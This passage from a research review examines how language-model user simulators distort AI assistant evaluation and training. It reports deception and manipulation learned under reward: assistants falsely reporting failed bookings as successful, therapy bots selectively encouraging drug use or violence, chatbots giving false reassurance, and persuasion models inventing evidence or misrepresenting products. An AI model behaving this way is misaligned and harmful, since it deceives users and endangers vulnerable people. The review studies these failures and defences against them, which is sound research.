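The assistant can't see these instructions. It has the shop's rules and tools for tasks such as looking up orders and processing returns. The rules allow only one return or exchange per delivered order. The assistant therefore has to find the order, work out that the return would save $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell Davis both amounts and process the return.

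When the simulator ends the conversation, a program compares the shop's database with the only correct result and checks that the assistant's messages contain both amounts. The assistant scores 1 if it passes both checks and 0 otherwise. The program doesn't check whether the assistant asked Davis to confirm the return, as the shop's rules require, so an assistant that skipped this step could still score 1.

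The simulator can make the assistant look worse or better than it is. If the simulator leaves out that Davis wants both amounts, the assistant may fail because of that omission. If the simulator gives all the details in its first message, the task becomes too easy.

### 451 people in place of the simulator

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 American adults play the customers instead. Three separate groups covered all 165 tasks, with an assistant based on GPT-5.2. The researchers then gave 31 language models the same role with the same assistant. They included models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 4.5 Haiku, and Gemini 2.0 Flash to Gemini 3.1 Pro, as well as nine open models and four trained to imitate users or people more generally.

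The difference between results with simulated and real users is called the sim-to-real gap, a term from robotics. To measure it, Zhou and colleagues average six scores into a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. Four of the scores cover behavior, and each combines several comparisons of the form

score = 100 × 2 × smaller value / (simulated value + human value)

For example, the customers simulated by GPT-4o were polite in 49.0 percent of their messages and people in 15.3 percent, which gives a score of 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or 48. The fifth score compares ratings of the assistant. For the sixth, the researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and compare the assistant's success rates at each level.

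| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style, such as length and politeness | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 | 30.8 |
| How much information they give, and when | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 | 50.8 |
| Questions and expressions of doubt | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 | 80.0 |
| Ratings of the assistant | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 | 67.4 |
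| Assistant's success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 | 86.0 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 | 62.0 |

The scores for people show how well the three groups agreed with one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best of the 31 simulators, but style accounts for about 42 percent of its distance from people. The style score includes the use of dashes, which make a message look artificial but hardly affect how easy a customer is to serve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has one of the lowest indexes, yet it matches the human success rates as closely as the groups of people matched one another. For a developer who mainly wants to know how often an assistant will succeed, the row for success rates is more useful than the total. Zhou and colleagues also recommend reporting the parts of the index separately.

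### Easy customers

When GPT-4o played the user, only 1 percent of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29 percent of people's. In a task about returning an air purifier, the assistant asked for a name and ZIP code. The person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o wrote a full sentence and explained that it didn't remember the order number. The person finished the task in eight messages and GPT-4o in three.

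In an airline task, the human user responded to a mix-up by writing "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the user, apologized when the assistant told it that a booking was for a different trip, then asked for three bags on that booking anyway. Across all the tasks, GPT-4o changed its plan in 19 percent of its messages, compared with 8 percent for people. However, Zhou and colleagues counted these changes using lists of words and phrases and didn't check whether the assistant had just made a mistake.

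*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) tests reactions more directly by comparing real users' next messages with simulated ones from the same point in a conversation. When the assistant challenged the user's stated position, the rate of pushback changed far less in the study's main GPT simulator than in real users. Instead of objecting, the simulator tended to repeat its request. It objected mostly when the assistant was factually wrong, and it even corrected the view it was supposed to hold. A developer using it to decide how often an assistant should disagree with people would underestimate how many would argue. A second GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real users.

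The assistant in Zhou and colleagues' study succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations when people played the customers. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played them, with a success rate as high as 77.8 percent. A company relying on the simulator that produced the highest rate would expect about 22 failures per 100 conversations instead of about 36.

Some of the extra failures with people may come from participants playing a role. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers on shop tasks from τ-bench. They blamed the user alone for 62 percent of the failures with people and 40 percent of those with simulators. A participant playing Mei Davis can misread what she wants, while a real customer would know what she wants but might explain it badly. Zhou and colleagues used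 GPT-5 to screen out conversations where participants played their roles poorly, which should have removed some of these mistakes. The success rate with real customers could still be somewhat higher than 63.6 percent.

Simulated feedback was also too favorable. When GPT-5.1 filled in the customer survey, its ratings of the assistant were higher than people's by 55 percent of the scale for human-likeness and 18 percent for overall performance. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the assistant had completed the task.

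The automatic check's results often differed from the people's judgments too. They considered the task a success in 71 percent of the conversations that failed the check, and a failure or only a partial success in 33 percent of those that passed. People can miss mistakes because a customer can't see the database, so they may leave happy after the assistant has sent a refund to the wrong card. But the check can also reject a good solution that the task's creators didn't expect.

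### Do newer models do better?

*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, tested later models on the five parts of the index other than ratings. GPT-5.5 scored 76.7, compared with 91.8 for people. The much older DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 76.4, so GPT-5.5 showed almost no progress over it.

When GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer, the assistant succeeded 82 to 84 percent of the time. Phan and colleagues compare this with 63.6 percent with human customers, the figure Zhou and colleagues got using a GPT-5.2 assistant. The new simulations used a GPT-5.5 assistant, so the difference may partly reflect a better assistant rather than easier customers.

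Newer models still say too much at the start. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) found that real users gave 56 percent of the relevant information in their first message, while GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 70 to 77 percent.

One likely reason is that developers train these models to be thorough, clear and agreeable, while users are often none of these. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, go further and conclude that better assistants make worse simulators. In one of their tests, a simulated user asks a multiple-choice question and the assistant replies that it doesn't know. GPT-4o, playing the user, then tried to answer its own question 61 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for the weaker GPT-4o-mini. But each model did better than the other on three of the paper's six measures.

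The evidence better supports the weaker claim that improving an assistant doesn't reliably make it a better user simulator. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the index rose from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 to 73.5 for GPT-5.1 but fell from 74.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 61.7 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, slightly below the much smaller Claude 3 Haiku.

Changing the simulator can also make the assistant appear to improve. Seshadri and colleagues kept GPT-4o as the assistant and replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer. The assistant's success rate rose from 67 to 76 percent. A company that upgraded its assistant and simulator together could credit the assistant with an improvement that came from the simulator.

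### Which customers does the simulator resemble?

Seshadri and colleagues compared simulated customers with people on 18 shop tasks. They chose tasks on which a GPT-4o assistant had succeeded half the time when GPT-4o played the customer. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 people in most groups.

Among Americans, the assistant succeeded 50.6 percent of the time with White speakers of Standard American English and 39.4 percent with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The simulation's estimate of 50 percent was almost exactly right for the first group and about 11 points too high for the second. The difference between the groups remained statistically significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the task. Because the researchers selected participants by both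 race and dialect, the study can't show how much each contributed.

The gap was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52 percent against 33 percent, but the 33 percent figure comes from only 22 people. Participants in India, Kenya and Nigeria, all under 35, had success rates between 43 and 46 percent. The differences between countries weren't statistically significant.

Seshadri and colleagues also report that simulators make the hardest tasks look too hard. Tasks that failed in all five simulated attempts succeeded 31 percent of the time with American users. Some of this gap is probably luck, since a task that succeeds in 20 percent of simulated attempts still has a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Luck in the simulated attempts can't explain the difference between the two American groups, because the researchers compared both with the same simulated results.

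Changing the prompt made the simulator match some groups better and others worse. When the researchers told it to limit its polite phrases, its success rates moved closer to those of the Black participants but further from those of the White participants. Giving it a typical name and a home city improved the match for India but worsened it for Kenya.

Zhou and colleagues had similar trouble with a prompt based on their own findings. They told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty and get frustrated after errors. Its politeness moved closer to the human level, but it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Giving a simulator a single habit may work better. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026), a simulator that wrote in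 fragments scored 79.6 on the shop tasks, compared with 72.0 for the standard simulator and only 66.6 for an emotional one.

### Training a model to be a user

Naous and colleagues built UserLM by training a small Llama model on most of a set of about 384,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT. The model learned to write the person's messages instead of the assistant's, based on a short summary of what the user wants, and to decide when to end the conversation. An AI-text detector gave UserLM's opening messages an average score of 80 percent human, compared with 90 percent for real users and 3 percent for GPT-4o.

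GPT-4o, as the assistant, scored 74.6 percent on 65 mathematics and programming tasks when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4 percent when UserLM did. Naous and colleagues consider the lower score more realistic, but no people did these tasks, so it could be too low. UserLM also added requirements that weren't in the task, such as a ban on certain built-in functions, more often than GPT-4o did as the user (43.8 against 1.1 percent). Some of these would make the tasks harder than intended.

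UserLM then did poorly when it played the customer in τ-bench. Its index of 62.0 was lower than that of most general-purpose models, and it sometimes introduced itself as a customer-service agent. The other three specialized models scored between 46.9 and 67.2. The assistant succeeded less often with all four than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' difficulty following complicated instructions rather than to realism.

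Newer specialized simulators have overtaken the general-purpose ones. On the five-part index, MIMESIS scored 80.2 and Osim-8B, a model from *OdysSim* (2026), scored 80.4, both ahead of GPT-5.5. Phan and colleagues trained MIMESIS on human conversations, including some in which users had explained why they wrote each message. They also rewarded it for 13 realistic behaviors, such as gradually changing its demands or refusing to clarify them. They built it mainly to help train assistants.

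Another approach rewards replies that a judge can't distinguish from a real person's. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, show a language model a user's earlier messages and two possible replies, one real and one simulated. The judge gives a score s from 1, if the real reply seems much more likely to be the user's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

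reward = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

so a score of 4, where the judge can't tell, earns 0.5, and any score from 5 to 7 earns 0.67. Without this cap, the simulator learned to write replies that the judge found more human than the real ones.

The team also asked 360 people to pick the real reply. In chats with assistants, they picked the method's simulated reply 57 percent of the time, the highest rate of the three models tested. But a perfect imitation would be picked 50 percent of the time, and ordinary fine-tuning was already closer to that, at 49 percent. On Reddit comments, the method reached 50 percent, up from 41 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. Training with a simpler reward for resembling the real reply did about as well, at 52 percent.

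Gul and colleagues found that a language model is a poor judge of whole conversations. They trained a new version, UserLM-2.0, with rewards for communicating what the user wants and for fooling a detector, which they retrained as the simulator improved. When they replaced the detector with a language-model judge, 14 to 25 percent of the conversations passed as natural, compared with 42 percent when they didn't reward naturalness. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because detectors can pick up regularities across a conversation, such as the typical length of messages, that a person reading one reply wouldn't notice.

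With the retrained detector, 46.2 percent of UserLM-2.0's conversations were usable, meaning that they ended properly, included most of the necessary information and passed as real with at least one of three detectors. The figure was 14.1 percent for the best earlier simulator, 6.7 percent for GPT-5.6-Sol and 80.2 percent for real conversations. But passing one detector out of three is a lenient requirement. A detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0 gave the simulator's conversations an average 9 percent chance of being real. The equivalent figure for the version before these rewards was 25 percent, so the training made the simulator more useful but in one respect easier to recognize.

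### Does sounding human make a better test?

Simulated users can already pass for real ones in programming. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people compared pairs of coding sessions and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46 percent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. But a simulator that sounds like a real user can still produce the wrong success rate for the assistant, and *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) argues that developers need to test separately how human a simulator sounds and whether it produces the right success rate.

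*SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) examined whether simulated search-engine users that are harder to distinguish from people are also better at ranking search systems. The correlation was only 0.09. Ranking ability correlated more strongly with how closely a simulator matched the depth at which people click in the results (0.43 in absolute value).

A developer choosing between two assistants needs to know which is better. The τ-bench studies provide little evidence on whether simulators rank assistants correctly, because Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues each tested people with only one assistant. An error that is the same for every assistant cancels out in a comparison, as in the tax office's experiment. But a simulator could rank the worse assistant higher if it overrates assistants that rely on customers to volunteer information more than it overrates others. Checking for this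 would require people to try several assistants on the same tasks.

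## What goes wrong when a system is optimized against simulated users?

Optimizing a product, message or assistant against simulated users usually improves real results less than the simulation predicts. Sometimes real results don't improve, and they can get worse. Whether a developer picks the highest-scoring of many drafts or trains a model for hundreds of steps to raise its simulated score, the process favors outputs that the simulation overrates as well as outputs that are really good.

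### Choosing the best of many

Suppose the tea company writes 10 slogans and has simulated customers score them. Each score is the slogan's true value plus an error. The true values and errors are independent, and both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The company picks the slogan with the highest score.

| Number of slogans | Winner's average score | Winner's average true value |
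|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Selection still helps, since a slogan picked at random would have an average value of 0. But the real gain is only half of the promised one, because a slogan usually needs both quality and luck to win. In general,

expected true value = score × variance of true values / (variance of true values + variance of errors)

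which here is the score times 1/(1 + 1). If the company compares 10 versions of the same slogan, their true values might have a standard deviation of only 0.5. The fraction is then 0.25/1.25, so only a fifth of the promised gain is real.

This is the optimizer's curse, which *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) traces to Harrison and March (1984) and Smith and Winkler (2006). It is also called the winner's curse, a name that comes from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item tends to win it. In a 1969 sale of Alaskan oil leases, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids $370 million, according to *Decision System Engineering* (2026).

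The problem gets worse when a developer tries one change after another and keeps those that seem to help. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* gives a calculation that applies to the company's chatbot. Suppose a typical change lowers customer satisfaction by 2 points, and the test's error has a standard deviation of 2 points. About 16 percent of these harmful changes will look like improvements, by an average of about 1 point each. A developer who keeps them all will record steady progress while the chatbot gets worse.

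If the errors were random every time, the company could score the winning slogan again with new simulated customers, and the second score would be right on average. But a simulation that overrates a slogan because of how the model works will probably overrate it again.

### Errors that an optimizer can find

In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show how large the resulting false gains can be. They studied software that assigns refugees to cities so that more of them find work, using artificial data in which no method could do better than random assignment. When they used a statistical model to choose the assignments and a model to estimate the results, the estimated gain in employment was about 60 percent.

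A common precaution is to train one model on half the data to make the choices and a second model on the other half to evaluate them. Bastani and colleagues prove that this doesn't solve the problem if both models are wrong in the same way. Of 55 papers sampled from the journal *Management Science*, 53 relied on model-based estimates of this kind. Such estimates can be right that there is a gain. After seeing the critique, one of the teams that had developed refugee matching found gains with a method that doesn't rely on a model's predictions. But a consultancy that uses the same simulated customers to pick a campaign and to estimate its effect has no good evidence that the campaign works.

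When simulated users' errors are random, choosing from more slogans still raises the winner's true value, though ever more slowly, but when the errors are systematic, more optimization can lower it. Suppose a program rewrites the tea company's advertisement and can add health claims. Each claim attracts some buyers, but too many claims make people suspicious, and simulated customers are less suspicious than real ones. Suppose also that x claims change real sales by 3x − x² percent and simulated sales by 3x − x²/4 percent.

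| Health claims | Simulated sales | Real sales |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | +2.75% | +2% |
| 2 | +5% | +2% |
| 3 | +6.75% | 0% |
| 4 | +8% | −4% |
| 6 | +9% | −18% |

If the company's past advertisements made at most one health claim, a comparison with past sales would suggest the simulation is fairly accurate. The program would still choose six claims, where simulated sales are highest. Pushing a score so far that the real goal stops improving or gets worse is called over-optimization. *Decision System Engineering* cites a known case from language models, in which a developer generates many answers and keeps the one a scoring model rates highest. As the number of answers grows, that score keeps rising, while a more trustworthy score peaks and then falls.

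### Training against one simulator

The same pattern appeared in *LOGIGEN* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026), in which a team mostly from the Chinese technology company Baidu trained a customer-service agent based on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The team used reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model so that it behaves more in ways that earn a reward. The agent practiced on customers played by DeepSeek-V3.2. One version of the training set the simulator's temperature to 0.1, which made its messages very predictable, and another set it to 1.0.

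The agent with the predictable customers learned faster and earned higher rewards. The team then tested it on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. Its results stayed high throughout training when DeepSeek still played the customers, but when GPT-4.1 played them, its score on shop tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. The agent trained with the more varied customers earned lower rewards, but its results with GPT-4.1 held steady or improved, and it eventually overtook the other agent.

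The agent was rewarded only if the shop's database ended up in the right state, so it couldn't earn the reward just by sounding helpful. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to phrase questions in ways that drew extra hints or convenient replies from DeepSeek. But GPT-4.1 is also a simulator, so the experiment doesn't show how either agent would do with people.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) did include tests with people. The researchers trained copies of one small assistant against different simulators and kept everything else the same. One simulator was an ordinary language model told to play a user, and another was the same model fine-tuned on the users' side of real conversations with ChatGPT. AI judges scored the conversations, and the scores were the reward.

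Afterwards, 283 people wrote a blog post, a story or a personal statement with two assistants side by side. They chose the better response in each of at least five rounds. The table compares these choices with the scores out of 100 that the AI judges gave when simulators played the users.

| User | Untrained assistant | Trained against role-playing model | Trained against simulator fitted to human messages |
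|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing model | 68.5 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| Fitted simulator | 60.9 | 72.9 | 82.5 |
| Another fitted simulator, not used in training | 61.1 | 73.0 | 82.8 |
| People (wins against the untrained assistant) | – | 51% | 58% |

Training the assistant against the role-playing model raised its score with that model by 20 points, but people liked it no better than the untrained version. They preferred the assistant trained against the simulator fitted to human messages, both to the untrained version and to the one trained against the role-playing model (57 percent). The assistant they preferred also did at least as well with the role-playing model as the one trained against it.

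Making the role-playing model more realistic helped somewhat. On WildBench, a test built from real users' requests, the basic version produced an assistant that beat the untrained one 55 percent of the time. Starting each conversation with a real user's message raised this to 60 percent, and adding personas raised it to 61. The fitted simulator reached 68 percent and a larger fitted simulator reached 75, while larger role-playing models did not significantly improve the result. WildBench slightly favors the fitted simulators because its requests come from the same collection of conversations they were trained on. The study with people had no such bias, but it covered only writing. On WildBench, the choice of simulator made little difference for mathematics and programming, where an answer's quality depends less on the conversation.

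### Sales pitches, speeches and posts

The assistant trained against the role-playing model at least did no visible harm. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked for harm in texts that compete for an audience. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics, speeches for congressional candidates and social media posts about news stories. They prompted the models to stay true to the product description, biography or article.

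For each item, the model wrote two texts, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 simulated people who chose between them. The people's biographies came from an existing dataset, which includes fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. One method trained the model to write more like the texts that most of the simulated people chose. A second method also trained it to predict the reasons they gave.

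After the second kind of training, simulated people preferred Llama's texts to those of its untrained version 56 percent of the time for sales, 55 percent for speeches and 52 percent for posts. The figures for Qwen were 51, 53 and 58 percent. GPT-4o then checked about 1,000 texts of each kind for problems. The table gives the share of texts with each problem, followed by the relative change from the untrained model.

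| Problem | Model | Untrained | Trained on choices | Trained on choices and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% (+57%) | 1.3% (+40%) |
| | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% (+6%) | 2.6% (+14%) |
| Populist language in speeches | Qwen | 26.7% | 30.0% (+12%) | 29.9% (+12%) |
| | Llama | 23.0% | 24.5% (+6%) | 25.0% (+8%) |
| Disinformation in speeches | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% (+22%) | 7.2% (+27%) |
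| | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% (+26%) | 6.4% (+26%) |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | Qwen | 1.6% | 1.7% (+6%) | 1.9% (+16%) |
| | Llama | 1.0% | 1.2% (+27%) | 1.4% (+40%) |
| Disinformation in posts | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% (+139%) | 4.8% (+189%) |
| | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% (−15%) | 5.5% (−29%) |

In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. In another, it reported 80 deaths in a bombing when the article said at least 78. The check for disinformation flagged any number that wasn't in the source text, even if it was true. Populist language is also a questionable measure of harm, since many human candidates use it sincerely.

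The relative changes make some small differences look large. The 57 percent rise in misrepresentation is about 5 more pitches in every 1,000. Each check used about 1,000 texts, so most of the changes in the table could individually be due to chance. The clear exception is disinformation in posts, which rose for Qwen and fell for Llama. The overall pattern is somewhat better evidence, because the other four problems became more common in both models with both kinds of training.

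The paper's summary also combines results from different experiments. It puts a 6.3 percent increase in sales next to a 14.0 percent rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but they come from different training methods. For elections, the summary combines Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism. The social media figures do come from a single model and method. The harm doesn't always come with a benefit. When Qwen was trained only on choices, misrepresentation rose by 57 percent, but its pitches won almost no extra sales.

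El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Misrepresentation and populist language again rose for both models with both methods. But the other three problems became less common in 7 of the 12 combinations of problem, model and method. The amount of harm from the training therefore seems to depend on who is in the simulated audience.

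Finally, the researchers asked people to compare Llama's sales pitches from before and after the second kind of training. People chose the trained version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 percent, almost exactly what the simulation had predicted. The choices came from only 38 people and covered 49 products, so they provide less evidence than 925 independent choices would. The comparison also covered only one of the two models and one of the three tasks.

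### A wrong simulator or a wrong goal

One way optimization against simulated users can cause harm is that the system learns to exploit the simulator's errors about people. For example, a sales agent might learn to pitch too often because simulated parents were more receptive than real ones. A more accurate simulator would prevent this.

The other is that the simulator correctly predicts what people will choose, but their choices are a poor guide to what is good for them. A shopper who can't check what a watch case is made of may well prefer the pitch that falsely calls it silicone. A perfect simulator would reproduce that preference, so making the simulator more accurate wouldn't remove the lie and might make the lies more convincing.

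The human test suggests that El and Zou's simulator was accurate about the sales pitches, but it doesn't show that people preferred the deceptive ones. GPT-4o flagged only 2.6 percent of the trained model's pitches as deceptive, so most of the model's advantage must have come from something else, perhaps livelier writing. Comparing people's choices for flagged and unflagged pitches would help separate the effect of deception from other effects. El and Zou point out that real users can draw on outside knowledge and may penalize invented claims.

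Stronger training can produce much more deception. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models play the prosecutor in historical London trials. Each trial had a fixed list of evidence, and another language model played a juror. The reward was almost entirely the increase in the juror's estimated probability of convicting.

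The smaller prosecutor model raised the probability given by a stubborn juror, which started at 10 percent, by 49 points before training and 86 points after. Invented evidence rose from about one claim per trial to more than six. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, but the reward did not favor them. Some of the inventions were probably mistakes, because training also made the models worse at recognizing their own false claims. No people served as jurors, so the study can't show whether the false claims would also persuade people or only a gullible simulator.

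### Users who reward bad answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deliberately made simulated users reward bad behavior. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama-3-8B on a simulated thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each conversation. In one task, the assistant tried to book a trip and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to earn a thumbs-down, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. A real customer might also be pleased with this answer until they found out that they had no booking.

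In another task, the assistant played a therapist, and some users gave a thumbs-up when it encouraged them to take drugs or commit violence. Even when only 2 percent of users were like this, the assistant learned to identify and encourage them while giving everyone else normal advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference from the model before this training. Because the researchers designed these users to reward harmful advice, the experiment shows what training can do when such users exist but doesn't measure how common they are.

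The assistant could target these users because the conversations contained clues about them. A follow-up, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), tested what happens when users keep their wishes to themselves. It used an existing system for training empathetic chatbots, in which about a quarter of the simulated users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. The team varied this share from 0 to 50 percent, then tested the chatbots on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they had behaved badly. Other Reddit users had already judged half of these people to be at fault.

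The untrained chatbot told 34 percent of the people at fault that they had done nothing wrong. Training without validation-seeking users left this figure about the same. It rose by 3 to 4 percentage points for each 10-point increase in the share of validation-seekers among the training users. The chatbots also became more supportive of people who were not at fault, so the training had lowered the standard for everyone. They distinguished the two groups at least as well as before.

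Asking for honesty hardly helped: when a quarter or half of the simulated users in training sought validation, the chatbots' false reassurance rose by about 13 points for people who simply posted their story and 11 points for those who also asked to be told if they were wrong. When the simulated users' goals were visible during training, the chatbot instead learned to reassure people selectively, much as in the 2024 experiment. It reassured at least 96 percent of people who asked for validation, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter with others.

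A developer who chooses the mix of simulated users therefore also chooses how readily the chatbot will side with people. If the mix contains too many validation-seekers, the simulated population is wrong. But if a quarter of real users do want validation, the mix may be accurate, and the problem is using their satisfaction as the reward. Zhang and colleagues found that common tests of flattery and empathy did not detect the change. Five of the six published empathetic chatbots they tested were also more likely than the models they were built from to reassure people who were at fault and had asked for honesty.

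### Defenses

Varying the simulated users is the simplest defense, and it worked in the LOGIGEN experiment, where the only change was a higher temperature. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) also reports that models trained to persuade a mixture of simulated listeners who reason in different ways changed beliefs more on new cases than models trained on a single type. But variety defends only against overfitting to one simulator, and a model that has learned to deceive many kinds of listeners is more dangerous than one that can deceive only one.

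Adding difficult users isn't always enough either. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) trained agents with simulated users who left out information. In one comparison, these agents started with a lower success rate with forthcoming users. Their success rate therefore fell less when users became less forthcoming, which made them seem more robust.

Developers can also test with a simulator that they didn't use for training. A drop in performance, like the one when GPT-4.1 replaced DeepSeek, is a good reason to stop. A high score is weaker evidence. In Suh and colleagues' study, the assistant trained against the role-playing model scored 12 points higher than the untrained one with both fitted simulators, but people noticed no improvement. The AI judges may have shared preferences that people didn't have. A second simulator can also share the errors of the first, as happens with opinion polls.

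Fitting the simulator to human data has the best support, because Suh and colleagues confirmed the benefit with people. Phan and colleagues have so far tested agents trained with their simulator, MIMESIS, only on simulated users. Across eight environments, these agents did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 when any of nine other simulators played the user.

Accuracy matters more in longer conversations, where errors build up. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove a limit on how far simulated and real results can differ:

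difference ≤ R × [Hδ₁ + (H − 1)δ₂ + … + δ_H]

Here H is the number of turns, R is the largest possible reward per turn, and δ is the average difference between the simulator's reply and a real user's at each turn. If δ is the same at every turn, the sum is 15δ for 5 turns and 55δ for 10. This is a worst case, so real differences may be much smaller. The same paper reports that role-playing simulators often accept wrong answers or give away the correct one, which lets an assistant earn rewards without solving the task.

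A fitted simulator may also become less accurate as training changes the assistant. The one in Suh and colleagues' study was trained on conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so it has no data on how people react to behavior those models never showed. Suh and colleagues suggest retraining the simulator periodically, or starting from real conversations and simulating only a few turns, but neither measure would stop an assistant from telling people what they want to hear.

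Another option is to limit the optimization, by stopping early or penalizing the model for moving too far from its original behavior. In the LOGIGEN experiment, stopping at the peak would have avoided the later fall, but the peak was visible only in the tests with GPT-4.1. The same distance from the original model also doesn't always mean the same amount of harm. Zhang and colleagues compared chatbots that had moved equally far and found that false reassurance rose with the share of validation-seekers, and that without such users it didn't rise at any distance.

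Developers can penalize bad behavior directly, but the system may learn a less obvious version of it. When Williams and colleagues removed harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to talk users out of booking. Mixing in ordinary safety training data, even as three-quarters of the total, did little to reduce the harmful therapy advice but improved the model's scores on safety tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that training models to be truthful can reward deception that is harder to detect.

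Wei and colleagues had more success when they told the prosecutor which methods were acceptable, showed it a few honest examples and subtracted points for dishonest methods. This combination balanced persuasion and honesty better than any of the measures alone. Training the model to recognize invented evidence didn't reliably make it more honest.

Whichever defense is used, the final version needs a test with new people. If people really choose it over the old version 58 percent of the time, about 300 independent choices are enough to detect that preference in four tests out of five. If the tea company tests five slogans on people and picks the best, the winner's curse still applies in a milder form, so the company needs to test the winner on another group to get an unbiased estimate of its effect.

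Live tests can show that optimizing against a model of users has worked, at least by the measure the company chose. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes such tests of the recommendation system for the short-video app Kuaishou. Training on a model's predictions of users' reactions raised the time people spent in the app by 0.27 percent, and training on their actual reactions raised it by 0.30 percent. New follows rose by 7.3 percent with the predictions and 2.0 percent with the actual reactions.

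Such tests can't show whether people are better off for spending more time in the app. A preference test has the same limitation, and the pitch with the invented silicone case could easily pass one. To catch that kind of harm, a company has to check something other than approval, such as whether each claim in a pitch is in the product description, whether the booking exists, or whether customers are still satisfied a month later.

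## Can a small human sample correct simulated answers?

A random sample of people can correct a simulation's average error on a question, even when the simulation is badly wrong. But the corrected result is usually only slightly more precise than the human answers alone, because language models are poor at predicting which person will give which answer.

The tea company could use human answers in two ways. It could compare simulated and real answers to its past surveys and, if they match well, rely on the simulation for the next tea. Or it could survey some people about the next tea, measure the simulation's error against their answers, and subtract that error from the simulated result.

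### Trusting a good record

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) argues that past agreement between simulated and human answers can't justify firm conclusions about people in a new study. One reason is that the model may have been trained on the earlier human results, which researchers rarely check for.

Their other argument applies even to a model that has seen none of the studies and is nearly always right. Suppose half of women and half of men prefer tea A. A simulation predicts 95 percent of each group correctly, but it wrongly assigns the remaining women to tea A and the remaining men to tea B. It therefore puts support for A at 55 percent among women and 45 percent among men. The overall figure is correct, but the company sees a 10-point gap between women and men that doesn't exist. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Naoki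 Egami and colleagues in which predictions that were 90 percent accurate biased an estimate by roughly 30 percent. The 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 percent of the time.

To rule this out, a researcher would have to show that the model's errors are unrelated to everything in the analysis. That requires the human data the simulation was supposed to replace.

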